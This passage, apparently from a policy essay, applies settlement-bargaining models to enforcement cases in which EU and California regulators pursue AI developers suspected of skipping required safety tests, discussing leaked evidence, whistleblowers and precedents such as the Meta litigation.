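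Even a developer with perfect records may gain nothing by producing them. Suppose the records show that it has only a 20% chance of losing. Fighting would cost it an expected €75 million, so a regulator that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would demand €75 million to settle, and the developer would have revealed its defence without saving anything. If preparing the records cost it anything, or if they contained trade secrets, it would rather withhold them.

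The AI Office could change this by promising to share the saving. If it settled with that developer for €60 million, the midpoint of the range, the developer would save €15 million by coming forward. A public authority should also close the case if the records convince it that the tests took place, which a plaintiff seeking money might not do. Developers that ran their tests will be more willing to open their files if they trust the authority to do this.

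Otherwise the Office has to compel disclosure. In the models that Daughety and Reinganum survey, forcing the informed side to hand over its evidence reduces the number of trials. This is another reason to send a request for information before discussing terms.

### Why larger fines mean more contested cases

The European fine rises with turnover, so one developer can be fined three times as much as another for the same breach. The table keeps each side's costs at €15 million and the range at 20% to 80%.

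| Developer's turnover | Maximum fine | Demand | Share that fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3.3 billion | €100 million | €65 million | 50% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €225 million | 83% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €465 million | 92% |

Settling saves €30 million in every row, but a ten-point difference in the odds is worth €10 million to the smallest developer and €60 million to the largest. A larger fine therefore makes what the developer knows more valuable without increasing the saving from settling. A legislature that raises the maximum fine to deter breaches should expect more litigation unless it also gives the regulator better access to records.

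The effect depends on legal costs growing more slowly than fines. If developers facing €600 million fines and the Commission both spent twice as much on lawyers, 83% of those developers would fight, as before. Companies spend more when more is at stake, but a case about whether a company ran a set of tests does not need twice as many witnesses if the company is twice as big.

Very small penalties cause the opposite problem. Suing over a single skipped test under SB 53 could cost California more than the $1 million maximum penalty. A developer that thought the Attorney General cared only about the money would not settle, because it would not expect a lawsuit.

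### Whether the regulator would really go on

Bebchuk's model assumes that the regulator will go to trial against every developer that refuses to settle. But the developers that refuse have the best defences, so a refusal should make the regulator less confident of winning, and it may no longer think the case worth pursuing.

Nalebuff (1987), in *Credible Pretrial Negotiation*, found that a plaintiff can undermine its own threat to sue by asking for too little. If the demand is low, only defendants with excellent defences refuse it, and they are not worth suing. The plaintiff therefore has to ask for enough that some defendants with weaker defences also refuse, which makes the remaining cases worth bringing.

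Suppose the AI Office has only the leaked page, from a sender who has stopped replying, and its chance of winning is somewhere between zero and 40%. Going ahead would cost it €45 million, including the value of other investigations it would have to shelve. With an average chance of 20%, the case is worth €60 million before settlement talks, so it seems worth pursuing. Bebchuk's formula gives a demand of €75 million, which developers with a chance of losing below 20% would refuse. Those developers would lose 10% of the time on average, so a case against one of them is worth €30 million and costs €45 million. The Office would drop it, and developers that foresaw this would have little reason to pay.

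The Office has to raise its demand to €105 million. Developers with less than a 30% chance of losing then refuse. Their average chance of losing is 15%, which makes a case against one of them worth €45 million, just enough to justify continuing. But three-quarters of developers now refuse instead of half. A weak case therefore leads to a higher demand than the formula suggests, and to fewer settlements.

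If fighting a case cost the Office only €15 million, an average 5% chance of winning a €300 million fine would be enough to make its threat to fight credible. A leak alone may not give it even that chance. An anonymous document cannot prove a breach by itself in an EU court, so a developer that knows its records contain nothing damaging can refuse to settle with little risk.

The same difficulty arises if the parties bargain before the investigation is complete. In Franzoni (1999), *Negotiated Enforcement and Credible Deterrence*, a prosecutor negotiates first and can't commit to how hard it will investigate if the talks fail. According to Daughety and Reinganum, investigations in this model are less thorough, penalties are lower and offences are more common than if the prosecutor could commit in advance. The AI Office could partly commit itself by publishing a policy of always obtaining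 the test logs before it discusses terms.

### Second offers, and offers from the developer

A regulator may find it hard to stick to its first demand. If a developer refuses to pay €225 million, officials know that its chance of losing is below 70%, and the same formula then gives a second demand of €195 million. A developer with a 75% chance of losing would have paid €225 million to avoid a fight, but it will wait if it expects the second demand.

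The models suggest that allowing repeated offers changes the timing of settlements more than the basic pattern. Daughety and Reinganum discuss a model in which the two sides can exchange offers indefinitely, and the outcome is the same as with a single offer. In a 1992 model by Kathryn Spier, the uninformed side makes a series of demands before a fixed trial date, and each extra round costs it money. Many cases settle at once and many others just before the trial, with few in between. The trial date could serve as the deadline in California, while in Brussels it would be the Commission's planned decision date. Officials who let that date slip would therefore weaken their own position.

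If the developer makes the offer, the regulator can try to infer from it what the developer knows, which economists call signalling. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published the standard model in 1986. Suppose, for simplicity, that the developer's chance of losing is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. A developer with an 80% chance of losing offers €225 million, which is what the Office would expect to gain from fighting the case, and one with a 20% chance offers €45 million. If the Office always accepted €45 million, no developer would offer more. The Office therefore has to refuse the low offer six times in seven, so that a developer with an 80% chance of losing gains nothing by making it.

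This hurts developers with good defences, because the Office usually takes them to court even when they have made a fair offer. About 43% of cases go to court, compared with 50% if the Office makes a single demand. If the developer's chance of winning can lie anywhere between 20% and 80%, about 83% of cases go to court under either method. Letting the developer make the first offer therefore does little to solve the problem of hidden records.

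### Uncertain costs

The regulator may also not know what a fight would cost the developer. Suppose both sides agree that the chance of a lasting fine is 50%, but the developer's costs could be from €5 million to €65 million, depending on how much a long case would disrupt its next release. The Office's best single demand is €175 million, and a third of developers refuse it even though both sides agree on the evidence.

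A developer may also gain from a long case. In the earlier appeal calculation, delaying payment was worth about €16 million to the company, which would cancel out the €15 million it spends on fighting. If its net cost of fighting is zero, the Office's best demand stays at €225 million, but the share of developers that refuse it rises from 83% to 92%. Charging higher interest on unpaid fines would remove part of the incentive to delay.

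### A regulator that wants more than money

Officials at the AI Office don't keep the fines they collect, and they may care more about what other developers learn from a case. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, points out that private plaintiffs usually ignore the deterrent effect of their lawsuits and the value of a precedent. A public authority can consider both, which changes the settlements it will accept.

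Suppose the Office values a published decision explaining the testing duty at €15 million, whoever wins. That offsets its cost of fighting, so its best demand rises from €225 million to €240 million, and 92% of developers refuse. If the decision is worth €30 million or more, settling saves nothing overall, and the Office should fight even when both sides agree exactly on the odds. Early cases under a new law are most likely to produce decisions worth that much, because nobody yet knows what the testing duty requires.

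The developer may want to avoid publication just as much, for example because customers might sue. If a published decision would also cost it €15 million, the two effects cancel out, so the share that fight returns to 83% and the Office's demand remains at €240 million. The two sides can also agree on a payment and a published statement of what happened, which gives the Office part of the benefit of a decision without the cost of a fight.

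Settlements could strengthen or weaken deterrence. In the main example, a developer with an 80% chance of losing pays €225 million instead of the €255 million it would expect to lose by fighting, so skipping the tests costs it less. But Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, shows that the option to settle can lead to cases that nobody would otherwise bring. In his example, a victim has suffered $100,000 of harm and must spend $45,000 on preparation and $60,000 on a trial. Without the option to settle, the victim would lose money by suing, so the injurer would pay nothing. If the two can settle for $90,000, the victim prepares the case and the injurer pays. An understaffed AI Office may be in a similar position if it has enough staff to investigate many developers but to take only a few to court.

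The economists Michele Polo and Patrick Rey have modelled commitments, which are promises that an authority makes binding instead of finding a breach. In their model, a company knows whether its conduct is harmful and can offer a commitment once the authority opens a case. The authority either accepts the offer or pays for an investigation that may find nothing. Allowing commitments weakens enforcement when the conduct is probably harmful, because companies know they can escape with a promise. The effect is less clear when harm is less likely. The model concerns competition law, but the same reasoning suggests that the AI Office should be slow to accept a promise of better testing from a developer whose own list shows no tests, and more open to one when the only evidence is an ambiguous memo.

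## Settling when the regulator knows more than the developer

The AI Office does not have to reveal its evidence until the Commission sends preliminary findings, so for months it may be the better informed side in settlement talks. Suppose the manager who signed the invented developer's safety assessment has left, the test logs are missing, and the company's lawyers can't find out whether anyone ran the tests. They suspect somebody has sent the Office evidence. It could be a screenshot from a stranger who has stopped replying, which would give the Commission a 20% chance of sustaining the €300 million fine, or the memo and an engineer who will testify to it, which would raise the chance to 80%. Officials know the exact chance, while the developer considers every value from 20% to 80% equally likely. Fighting still costs each side €15 million.

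### Why the developer has to refuse high demands

Officials with strong evidence will want to demand more than officials with weak evidence. But if the developer always took a high demand as a sign of strong evidence, officials who had only the screenshot would ask for the highest sum too. *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models a plaintiff who knows how much harm it has suffered and a defendant who has to infer this from the plaintiff's demand. *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2013) points out that the model is easy to adapt to cases where the defendant doesn't know the plaintiff's chance of winning. Here F is the fine and p is the Commission's chance of sustaining it.

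1. The Office demands pF plus the developer's €15 million in costs, which is what the developer would expect to lose by fighting. With a 20% chance it demands €75 million, and with a 50% chance €165 million.
2. The developer works out p from the demand. Paying and fighting then cost it the same, so it loses nothing by refusing some demands.
3. The Office receives pF plus €15 million if the developer accepts and expects pF minus €15 million if it refuses. A refusal therefore costs the Office €30 million.
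4. Asking for €1 million more brings in €1 million more whenever the developer accepts. To make bluffing unprofitable, the developer has to become less likely to accept, by one-thirtieth of the current chance for each extra €1 million.
5. The developer always accepts €75 million, because it could not do better in court even against the weakest evidence.

Together, these steps give the formula:

chance that the developer accepts = exp(−(p − lowest p) × F ÷ both sides' costs)

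Every €30 million added to the demand cuts the chance of acceptance to 37% of its previous level.

| Office's chance of winning | Demand | Chance that the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €75 million | 100% |
| 30% | €105 million | 37% |
| 40% | €135 million | 14% |
| 50% | €165 million | 5% |
| 80% | €255 million | 0.2% |

An Office with a 20% chance of winning can settle for €75 million with certainty. If it bluffs and asks for €105 million, the developer accepts 37% of the time. Otherwise the Office has to fight the case, which is worth €45 million to it, so bluffing brings in €67 million on average. An Office with a 30% chance of winning averages €86 million by asking for €105 million, so it has no reason to ask for less.

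The percentages make more sense as the share of developers that would accept each demand, because no company's lawyers would decide at random.

Averaged over the whole range, developers refuse 83% of demands, the same share as when they have the hidden information, but different cases go to court. When developers know more, those with the best defences fight, which lowers the regulator's average chance of winning in court to 45%. When the regulator knows more, its weakest cases settle, which raises that chance to 54%.

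The Office bears the whole cost of the developer's doubts about the evidence. The developer expects to lose €165 million on average, the same as if it could see the evidence. The Office averages €140 million after costs, but would average €165 million if it could prove how strong its evidence was.

The developer's refusal rate depends on the weakest case it thinks possible, not on how common weak cases are, so a reputation for bringing mostly strong cases would not help. The Office therefore has to rule weak cases out. If developers believed a published rule that the Office never discusses terms when its chance of winning is below 40%, they would accept a €165 million demand 37% of the time instead of 5%.

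The rule on who pays the lawyers can also affect how often cases go to trial. Reinganum and Wilde found that it has no effect if the two sides agree on the chance of winning and the plaintiff keeps the whole settlement, but here they don't agree on that chance. If the loser had to pay both sides' costs and the Office had a 30% chance of winning, the developer would accept its demand 33% of the time instead of 37%, because each percentage point in the chance of winning would be worth more.

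### If officials could show their evidence

The Office could avoid all this if it could show its evidence without losing anything by it and the developer could check that evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why people in that position end up revealing almost everything.

Suppose the Office's chance is equally likely to be 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% or 80%. If officials show nothing, the developer assumes the average of 50% and will pay up to €165 million. Officials with a 65% or 80% chance can get more by showing their evidence, so they do. The developer can then infer that silent officials have at most a 50% chance, and 35% on average, so it will pay them no more than €120 million. Officials with a 50% chance therefore show their evidence too, and then those with a 35% chance. Only officials with a 20% chance stay silent, so the developer can infer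 their chance from their silence.

Shavell's *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (1989) applied this reasoning to lawsuits, but found that plaintiffs with weaker cases can all stay silent and accept a standard offer from the uninformed defendant. Some cases still end in a fight if officials can't always show their evidence. Suppose the Office makes the demand and can show its evidence in half of its cases. Those cases all settle, but in the other half the developer still refuses 83% of demands, so about 42% of all cases end in a fight.

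### Why a leak is hard to show

Showing the memo to the developer could expose the engineer, as Stanley Adams's documents exposed him. By taking that risk, the Office could gain at most the €30 million that the two sides together would save in legal costs. It would also have to consider the reports it would lose from insiders who heard what happened to the engineer.

Showing the developer the memo can also make it less useful in court. Suppose the memo names one of three series of tests. A developer that has seen it could admit to skipping that series and invent records for the other two. The disclosure models assume that evidence is just as strong in court after the other side has seen it. If disclosure cut the Commission's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the expected fine would fall by €30 million, which would cancel the whole gain from settling.

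The developer may be unable to check the evidence. A screenshot from an anonymous account could be forged, and a company that has lost its own copy has nothing to compare it with.

The developer may not even know whether there is a leak. Financial economists have studied a similar problem since Ronald Dye's work in 1985. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (2024) explains that when a company announces nothing, investors can't tell whether it has no news or is withholding it. Similarly, when the Office says nothing about evidence, the developer can't tell whether the Office has none or is withholding it.

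The Office can have good reason to stay silent even when its evidence is strong. Suppose an engineer has sent it a photograph of handwritten notes from the meeting at which the manager agreed to skip the tests. The engineer will testify if the Commission opens proceedings but wants to remain anonymous until then, and the handwriting would identify the engineer at once. The Commission has a 70% chance of winning. In another case, officials have only the stranger's screenshot and a 20% chance of winning. They decline to say what they have in both cases.

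If half of the Office's cases are as strong as the first, and it can't show the evidence in 60% of those, then it will stay silent in 80 of every 100 cases, of which 50 are weak and 30 are strong. Its average chance of winning those 80 is 39%. A developer that assumes a silent Office has a weak case will expect a fight to cost it €75 million, when the average is €131 million.

In the version of the model described above, the developer correctly infers the strength of the evidence from the demand, so it would learn from a demand for €225 million that someone had talked, even if officials never mentioned a source. Reinganum and Wilde, in *Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems*, also analyse outcomes in which plaintiffs with different losses all make the same demand. The Office could likewise open every case of a certain kind with the same figure. But if that figure were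 €165 million, officials with an 80% chance of winning would give up €60 million compared with what they could expect from fighting.

### Showing strength without showing the leak

The Office has several ways to convince the developer that its evidence is strong while keeping the leak itself out of the developer's hands.

| Method | What the developer learns | Danger to the source | Main drawback |
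|---|---|---|---|
| Records obtained independently | Evidence that it can check against its own files | Low, if the requests looked routine | The records may no longer exist |
| Opinion of the developer's outside lawyer | The lawyer's view of the case, without the contents | One more person reads the leak | The lawyer can't ask the client about it |
| Neutral evaluator | An estimate of its chance of losing | One more person reads the leak | Both sides have to agree on the evaluator |
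| Preliminary findings | All the evidence that the Commission cites | High, if they cite the leak | They come late, after both sides have spent money |

Independent records are the best of these, even when they prove only part of the case. Suppose the developer's sign-off emails alone give the Commission a 60% chance of winning, and the insider's account raises it to 70%. Officials can discuss the emails without mentioning the insider. The developer then knows the chance is at least 60%, and it accepts a €225 million demand 37% of the time. If it thought the chance might be as low as 20%, it would accept less than 1% of the time.

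The developer's outside lawyer could read the leak under a strict confidentiality agreement. The Commission's rules already allow something similar after the preliminary findings, when outside advisers see the full file. A company is more likely to believe its own lawyer's advice to settle than the same advice from the Office. But the lawyer could not ask the client about a particular meeting or manager, because the question would reveal what the leak contained.

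A neutral evaluator, such as a retired judge, could read the evidence and give both sides a range for the Commission's chance of winning. Federal courts in northern California have offered a similar procedure since the 1980s, but the AI Act does not mention one. Suppose the range is 60% to 70%. If the developer makes the final offer, its best choice is €195 million, which the Office will accept wherever the chance falls in that range. If the Office makes the final demand, 37% of cases still end without a settlement, because officials with a 70% chance still have to distinguish their case from one with a 60% chance.

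The parties can also use a neutral person without showing that person any evidence. Daughety and Reinganum describe Robert Gertner and Geoffrey Miller's proposal for a settlement escrow, in which the plaintiff submits a demand to a third party and the defendant submits an offer. If the offer is higher than the demand, the third party sets the settlement at their average. Otherwise the third party says only that the figures did not overlap. If an Office submitted €140 million and a developer submitted €155 million, they would settle for €147.5 million, and neither could use the other's figure to ask for more.

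Linda Babcock and Claudia Landeo tested such an escrow in an experiment in which only the plaintiff knew the amount of the damage. With the escrow, more pairs settled, and they settled sooner and for amounts closer to the true damage. A public authority might still find it awkward to explain a penalty set by averaging two sealed numbers.

In California the state could ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the trial. In a model by Thomas Jeitschko and Byung-Cheol Kim, which Daughety and Reinganum summarise, the request itself signals a strong case because it costs money. Both sides then learn something about their chances from the judge's ruling. A refusal can make a settlement more likely because the plaintiff lowers its expectations, while a successful request can make it less likely. But the state would have to give the judge evidence, so this method suits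 a case with good independent records.

The Office could also spend visibly on a case, for example by hiring experts before the talks begin. In another model that Daughety and Reinganum discuss, the plaintiffs who invest in preparation generally have strong cases, but some with weaker cases also invest to look strong. Such spending is therefore only modest evidence that the Office's case is strong.

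### When both sides have something to hide

In most real cases, each side will know something the other does not. *Litigation and Settlement under Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Schweizer, 1989) analyses a dispute in which both sides receive private information before they negotiate. Under some conditions, the model has an outcome in which they avoid every unnecessary trial. But that outcome requires each side to draw implausible conclusions from the other's behaviour, and Schweizer's stricter tests of rationality rule it out.

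*Settlement Negotiations with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) models a dispute in which the plaintiff knows the amount of the damage and the defendant knows the chance that a court will find it liable. The AI case can fit this pattern. Suppose the Office knows how clearly the leak shows intent, which would set the fine between €180 million and €300 million. The developer knows from its records how likely the Commission is to prove the breach, a chance between 20% and 80%.

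If the Office makes the demand, developers can infer from the amount how much evidence of intent it has. An Office without evidence of intent demands €129 million, and 72% of developers refuse to pay. An Office with full proof of intent demands €254 million, and more than 99% refuse. If it could show the proof, it would demand only €225 million, and 83% would refuse. It has to demand the extra €29 million and accept more refusals because developers would take a lower demand as a sign that it had less evidence.

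Across the whole range of possible fines, about 96% of cases are fought rather than settled. If the developer could see the evidence of intent, the figure would be 79%.

If the developer makes the offer, it reveals what it knows by how much it offers, and it offers less than it would if the Office could see its records. Developers with worse records offer more and go to court less often. With these figures, about 96% of cases again go to court, but in general the share depends on which side makes the offer. Daughety and Reinganum found that if the two shares start out equal and one side's hidden information becomes more varied, there will be fewer trials if that side makes the offer than if the other does. They suggest that courts could therefore require defendants to make a good-faith offer before trial in suitable kinds of case.

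Hidden information on both sides also makes it harder to tell who has broken the rules. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1988 model of plea bargaining, only the prosecutor knows how strong the evidence is, and only the defendant knows whether they are guilty. A plea offer that signals a strong case attracts both guilty and innocent defendants. A developer that ran its tests but lost the logs might agree to a large settlement because it believed the Office had a convincing witness. Officials should therefore try to establish what happened before they settle.

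A developer with a very good defence may be able to end the case by disclosing its records. Farmer and Pecorino (2017), in *Costly Voluntary Disclosure with Negative Expected Value Suits*, found that a defendant will pay to disclose its information if this shows the plaintiff that the lawsuit would cost more than it would bring in. With the figures used here, the developer's records would have to cut the Commission's chance of winning below 5%.

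### Who makes the final offer

Some predictions hold whichever side makes the offer: hidden information leaves some cases unsettled, higher legal costs encourage settlement, and a wider range of possible outcomes discourages it. Daughety and Reinganum report similar results from models where both sides make offers at the same time.

Other predictions change with the order of the offers. The table again covers the case where only the Office has hidden evidence. The Office's chance of winning is between 20% and 80%, except in the second row.

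| | Office makes the final demand | Developer makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that end in a fight | 83% | 83% |
| The same, if the developer knows that the chance is between 60% and 70% | 37% | None |
| Office's average receipts after costs | €140 million | €137.5 million |
| Developer's average loss, including costs | €165 million | €162.5 million |
| What the Office gains by showing its evidence | Up to €30 million | Nothing |
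| What the developer gains by finding out what the Office has | Nothing | €27.5 million on average |

The fifth row is consistent with *Civil Litigation with Mandatory Discovery and Voluntary Transmission of Private Information* (Farmer and Pecorino, 2005), which found that the informed side will pay to disclose its evidence only if it makes the final offer and disclosure is not too expensive. Officials who showed strong evidence before the developer's final offer would have exposed their source and gained nothing, just as a developer gains nothing by showing good records before the Office's final demand.

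The last row matters for the source's safety. A developer that makes the final offer can save €27.5 million on average by learning what the Office has, so it has a strong financial reason to search employees' messages for the leak. If the Office makes the final demand, the developer can infer the strength of the evidence from the demand, and learning it earlier doesn't reduce what the developer pays. It may still want to find the engineer for other reasons, such as preparing its defence.

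Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a developer may offer commitments to reduce a large-scale risk, and the Commission may make them binding. Officials who hold leaked evidence could ask a neutral evaluator to narrow the range before they invite such an offer. With a range of 60% to 70%, the developer would gain only €15 million by learning more, and its best offer would settle the case.

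## What the record of settlements shows

By early December 2026, no developer appeared to have settled a case under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on models. The evidence on how such cases end comes from older fields and from the states' five-year pursuit of Meta after Frances Haugen leaked its internal documents.

### The forms a settlement can take

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a large-scale risk during its structured dialogue with the AI Office. If the Commission makes them binding, it closes the case without a fine. The hypothetical developer might offer to have an outside laboratory run the missing tests and to restrict the model if the results were bad.

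Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or the model's large-scale risks change significantly. But Article 101 does not list broken commitments among the grounds for a fine. The Commission might therefore have to prove the original breach years later, when engineers may have changed jobs and logs may have been deleted. That gives it another reason to obtain the test records before discussing settlement terms.

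Article 75b, which covers AI systems such as chatbots, is broader. A company can offer commitments about any relevant duty, and the AI Office must reject any that can't ensure effective compliance. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes breaking a binding commitment an offence in itself, with a maximum fine of 3% of turnover.

American settlements usually become either a consent order, which an agency issues, or a judgment that both sides ask a court to enter. Meta and 29 states asked for a judgment in their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The judge had to check that the deal was lawful and "fair, reasonable and equitable", but did not have to decide whether Meta had done what the states alleged. A company that violates such a judgment can be held in contempt of court.

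A modest early settlement can make a later leak much more useful to a regulator. In 2012 Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed to a Federal Trade Commission order about users' privacy and paid nothing. In March 2018, newspapers helped by the whistleblower Christopher Wylie reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties for breach of an order. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had breached the 2012 order.

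### No fixed discount in the AI Act

Since 2008, companies in EU cartel cases have been able to get 10% off their fine by settling and admitting their part in the cartel. Neither the AI Act nor its implementing regulation offers a similar discount. But Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments, including those in a code of practice, when it sets a fine. For AI systems, Article 99 also requires authorities to consider cooperation and whether the company reported the breach itself.

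The Commission could still reduce a fine without a formal scheme. In 2018 it halved the fine on the clothing company Guess, to just under €40 million, for cooperating in a competition case that did not involve a cartel.

A fixed 10% discount would do little to encourage settlement in the invented case. The developer would pay €270 million to settle, while fighting would cost it €15 million plus €300 million times its chance of losing. It would settle only if that chance were above 85%, so no developer in the earlier examples where the chance ranged from 20% to 80% would accept. Cartel members more often face a chance that high, because one of them has usually confessed and handed over evidence against the rest.

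Hellwig, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger (2018) studied 579 groups of companies that the Commission punished for cartels between 2000 and 2015. They used decisions from before the settlement procedure to predict how many companies would have appealed without it, and found that far fewer did appeal. A company that has admitted a breach has little left to dispute, so the AI Office could expect any deal that included an admission to save court time in a similar way.

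### Whether whistleblowers lead to larger penalties

Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, combined government records of employees' allegations with US enforcement actions for misleading financial statements between 1978 and 2012. When a whistleblower was involved, penalties were larger by an estimated $90 million or so per company, and executives' prison sentences were longer by an estimated two years or more. Penalties for employees were also larger, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

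Some of that difference may have nothing to do with what whistleblowers contribute. Employees are more likely to risk their jobs over a serious fraud than a minor one, and a serious fraud leads to a larger penalty with or without a whistleblower. Suppose there are 50 serious cases with penalties of €100 million and 50 minor ones with penalties of €10 million, and whistleblowers have no effect on the penalties. If whistleblowers come forward in 60% of the serious cases and 20% of the minor ones, the average penalty is €77.5 million in cases with a whistleblower and €40 million in the rest.

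Call and colleagues adjusted for how serious the cases were, but they could measure only what appears in the records. An employee may know that a fraud is worse than the records show, and may have come forward for that reason.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to testing cause and effect. They studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue companies that have defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Court rulings had made these suits more rewarding in some parts of the country than in others. Where the rewards improved, whistleblowers filed more suits, the Justice Department investigated for longer, and a larger share of suits ended in a settlement. If rewards had mainly attracted bad claims, the share that settled should have fallen. The study shows that paying insiders can produce useful cases, but not how much a tip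 adds to the penalty in a given case.

The Justice Department investigates each of these suits and then either joins it or declines. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. The department's decision looks like a good measure of the value of government support.

| Fiscal years | Recovered in suits the department joined | Recovered in suits it declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1991 | $128 million | $0.18 million |
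| 2025 | About $3.0 billion | About $2.3 billion |

The early figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, and the 2025 split comes from National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026). The gap in either period doesn't measure how much the department's help was worth, because the department tends to join the suits with the best evidence.

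The 2025 total could also shrink, because about $2.8 billion of it came from three verdicts still on appeal, according to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One judgment of about $1.6 billion, against the drug maker Janssen, probably makes up most of the money from declined suits. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits that year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but a single verdict can still distort the results.

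The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the best account of how tips help investigations. One whistleblower's information led staff to open a case. Another helped them identify witnesses and documents and write narrower requests, which saved much time. A group of whistleblowers who met staff repeatedly helped them widen both the investigation and the charges, and shared an award of about $12 million. The SEC chose these examples, so they don't show how often tips help in these ways.

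The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the total rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 2025. Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that the average award has since fallen further.

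Awards depend on the money the SEC collects. In one of the year's cases, the whistleblower had received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected anything. An AI reward scheme with the same terms would pay nothing for a leak that led only to better testing.

### Which predictions of the bargaining models held

Researchers can rarely see what each side knew during settlement talks, but Farber and White (1991) obtained a hospital's own assessments of the care behind 252 malpractice lawsuits. Patients seemed to know little at first about whether staff had been negligent. They sued to find out, then tended to drop the case if the care had been good and settle for money if it had been bad. The hospital was in much the same position as a developer with its test logs, so the study supports the prediction that access to records helps cases end without a trial.

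Waldfogel (1998) found a similar pattern in American federal courts. Case outcomes suggested that one side knew more than the other early in a lawsuit, but showed little sign of this among cases that reached trial. By then the two sides had exchanged evidence, and the remaining disputes looked more like honest disagreement about the odds of winning.

*Bargaining with Asymmetric Information* (Silveira 2017) applies Bebchuk's screening model to plea bargains in North Carolina. In the model, the defendant knows the chance of conviction and the prosecutor makes the offer. According to the estimates, lowering mandatory minimum sentences would greatly reduce total prison time but might increase the number of convictions. Defendants who risk less at trial have less reason to hold out for an acquittal, much as developers facing smaller fines are more likely to settle.

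Silveira also estimated that, for some types of case, more than 20% of defendants who now go to prison would be acquitted if the state banned plea bargains. This fits the warning that people with a real defence sometimes settle. But Silveira produced these estimates by applying the screening model to real cases, so they are not an independent test of the model.

Experiments can test the models more directly because the researcher controls what each player knows. Pecorino and Van Boening (2018) had pairs of participants play the screening and signalling games with the same amounts of money, changing only which player made the final offer. Hidden information led to costly disputes in both games, as the theory predicts.

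The theory is less accurate about who keeps the saving from a settlement. In bargaining experiments, participants who make a take-it-or-leave-it offer usually give up much of the saving, and recipients often reject offers that leave them almost nothing. In another of Pecorino and Van Boening's experiments, some players paid to reveal a strong case even though the theory predicted they would gain nothing. A developer with good records may therefore be more willing to open its files than the models suggest. However, its lawyers have far more at stake than students in a laboratory and may bargain harder.

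Parties' optimism about their own case can also prevent settlement. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the file of a real motorcycle accident and asked them to settle the case. When participants knew which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree. When they learned it only afterwards, 6% failed. Everyone had the same evidence, so better evidence alone will not remove this kind of disagreement. The AI Office could reduce it by asking officials who have not worked on a case to estimate the chance of winning before it makes a demand.

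### From Haugen's documents to Meta's payments

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the SEC and Congress, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September. One story described the company's research on how Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Within weeks, Facebook published two of the research presentations itself, with notes disputing the press's interpretation, so nobody had to prove that those two were genuine.

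Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026) traces the states' lawsuit to an investigation that a group of state attorneys general announced in November 2021, after the newspaper reports. But 44 attorneys general had already written to Facebook that May, asking it to drop a planned version of Instagram for children. The leak probably brought the investigation forward and helped officials identify which research to request, but they might have opened one without it.

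The states sued in October 2023 and went to trial on 18 August 2026, after spending nearly five years collecting evidence with their own legal powers. The separate New Mexico case shows most clearly how much such evidence can add, because the judge listed the exhibits behind each finding. The table shows some of the evidence in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

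| Evidence | Date | Could Haugen have copied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test finding that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers | June 2019 | Possibly |
| Presentation linking fewer notifications to less time spent on the app | May 2020 | Possibly |
| Staff chat blaming one feature for 80% of improper contacts between adults and minors | October 2020 | Possibly |
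| Study of teenagers' late-night use | August 2022 | No |
| Research on how far the apps interfere with young users' lives | June 2023 | No |
| Testimony of Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director | February 2026 | No |

Haugen had left before Meta's staff wrote the 2022 and 2023 documents, and the judge cited the study of late-night use from Meta's own exhibits. Even for documents old enough to have been in the leak, the state would have relied on Meta's copies, which are easier to authenticate. Béjar worked at Meta until 2015 and as a consultant there from 2019 to 2021, so he could explain under oath how its staff understood the problems.

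The judge also cited an expert's testimony that people can use Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations, but did not cite the leaked chatbot rules in that finding.

In March 2026 the New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The state had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. If a California court counted a developer's misled customers the same way under the Unfair Competition Law, 75,000 of them would mean a penalty of up to $187.5 million.

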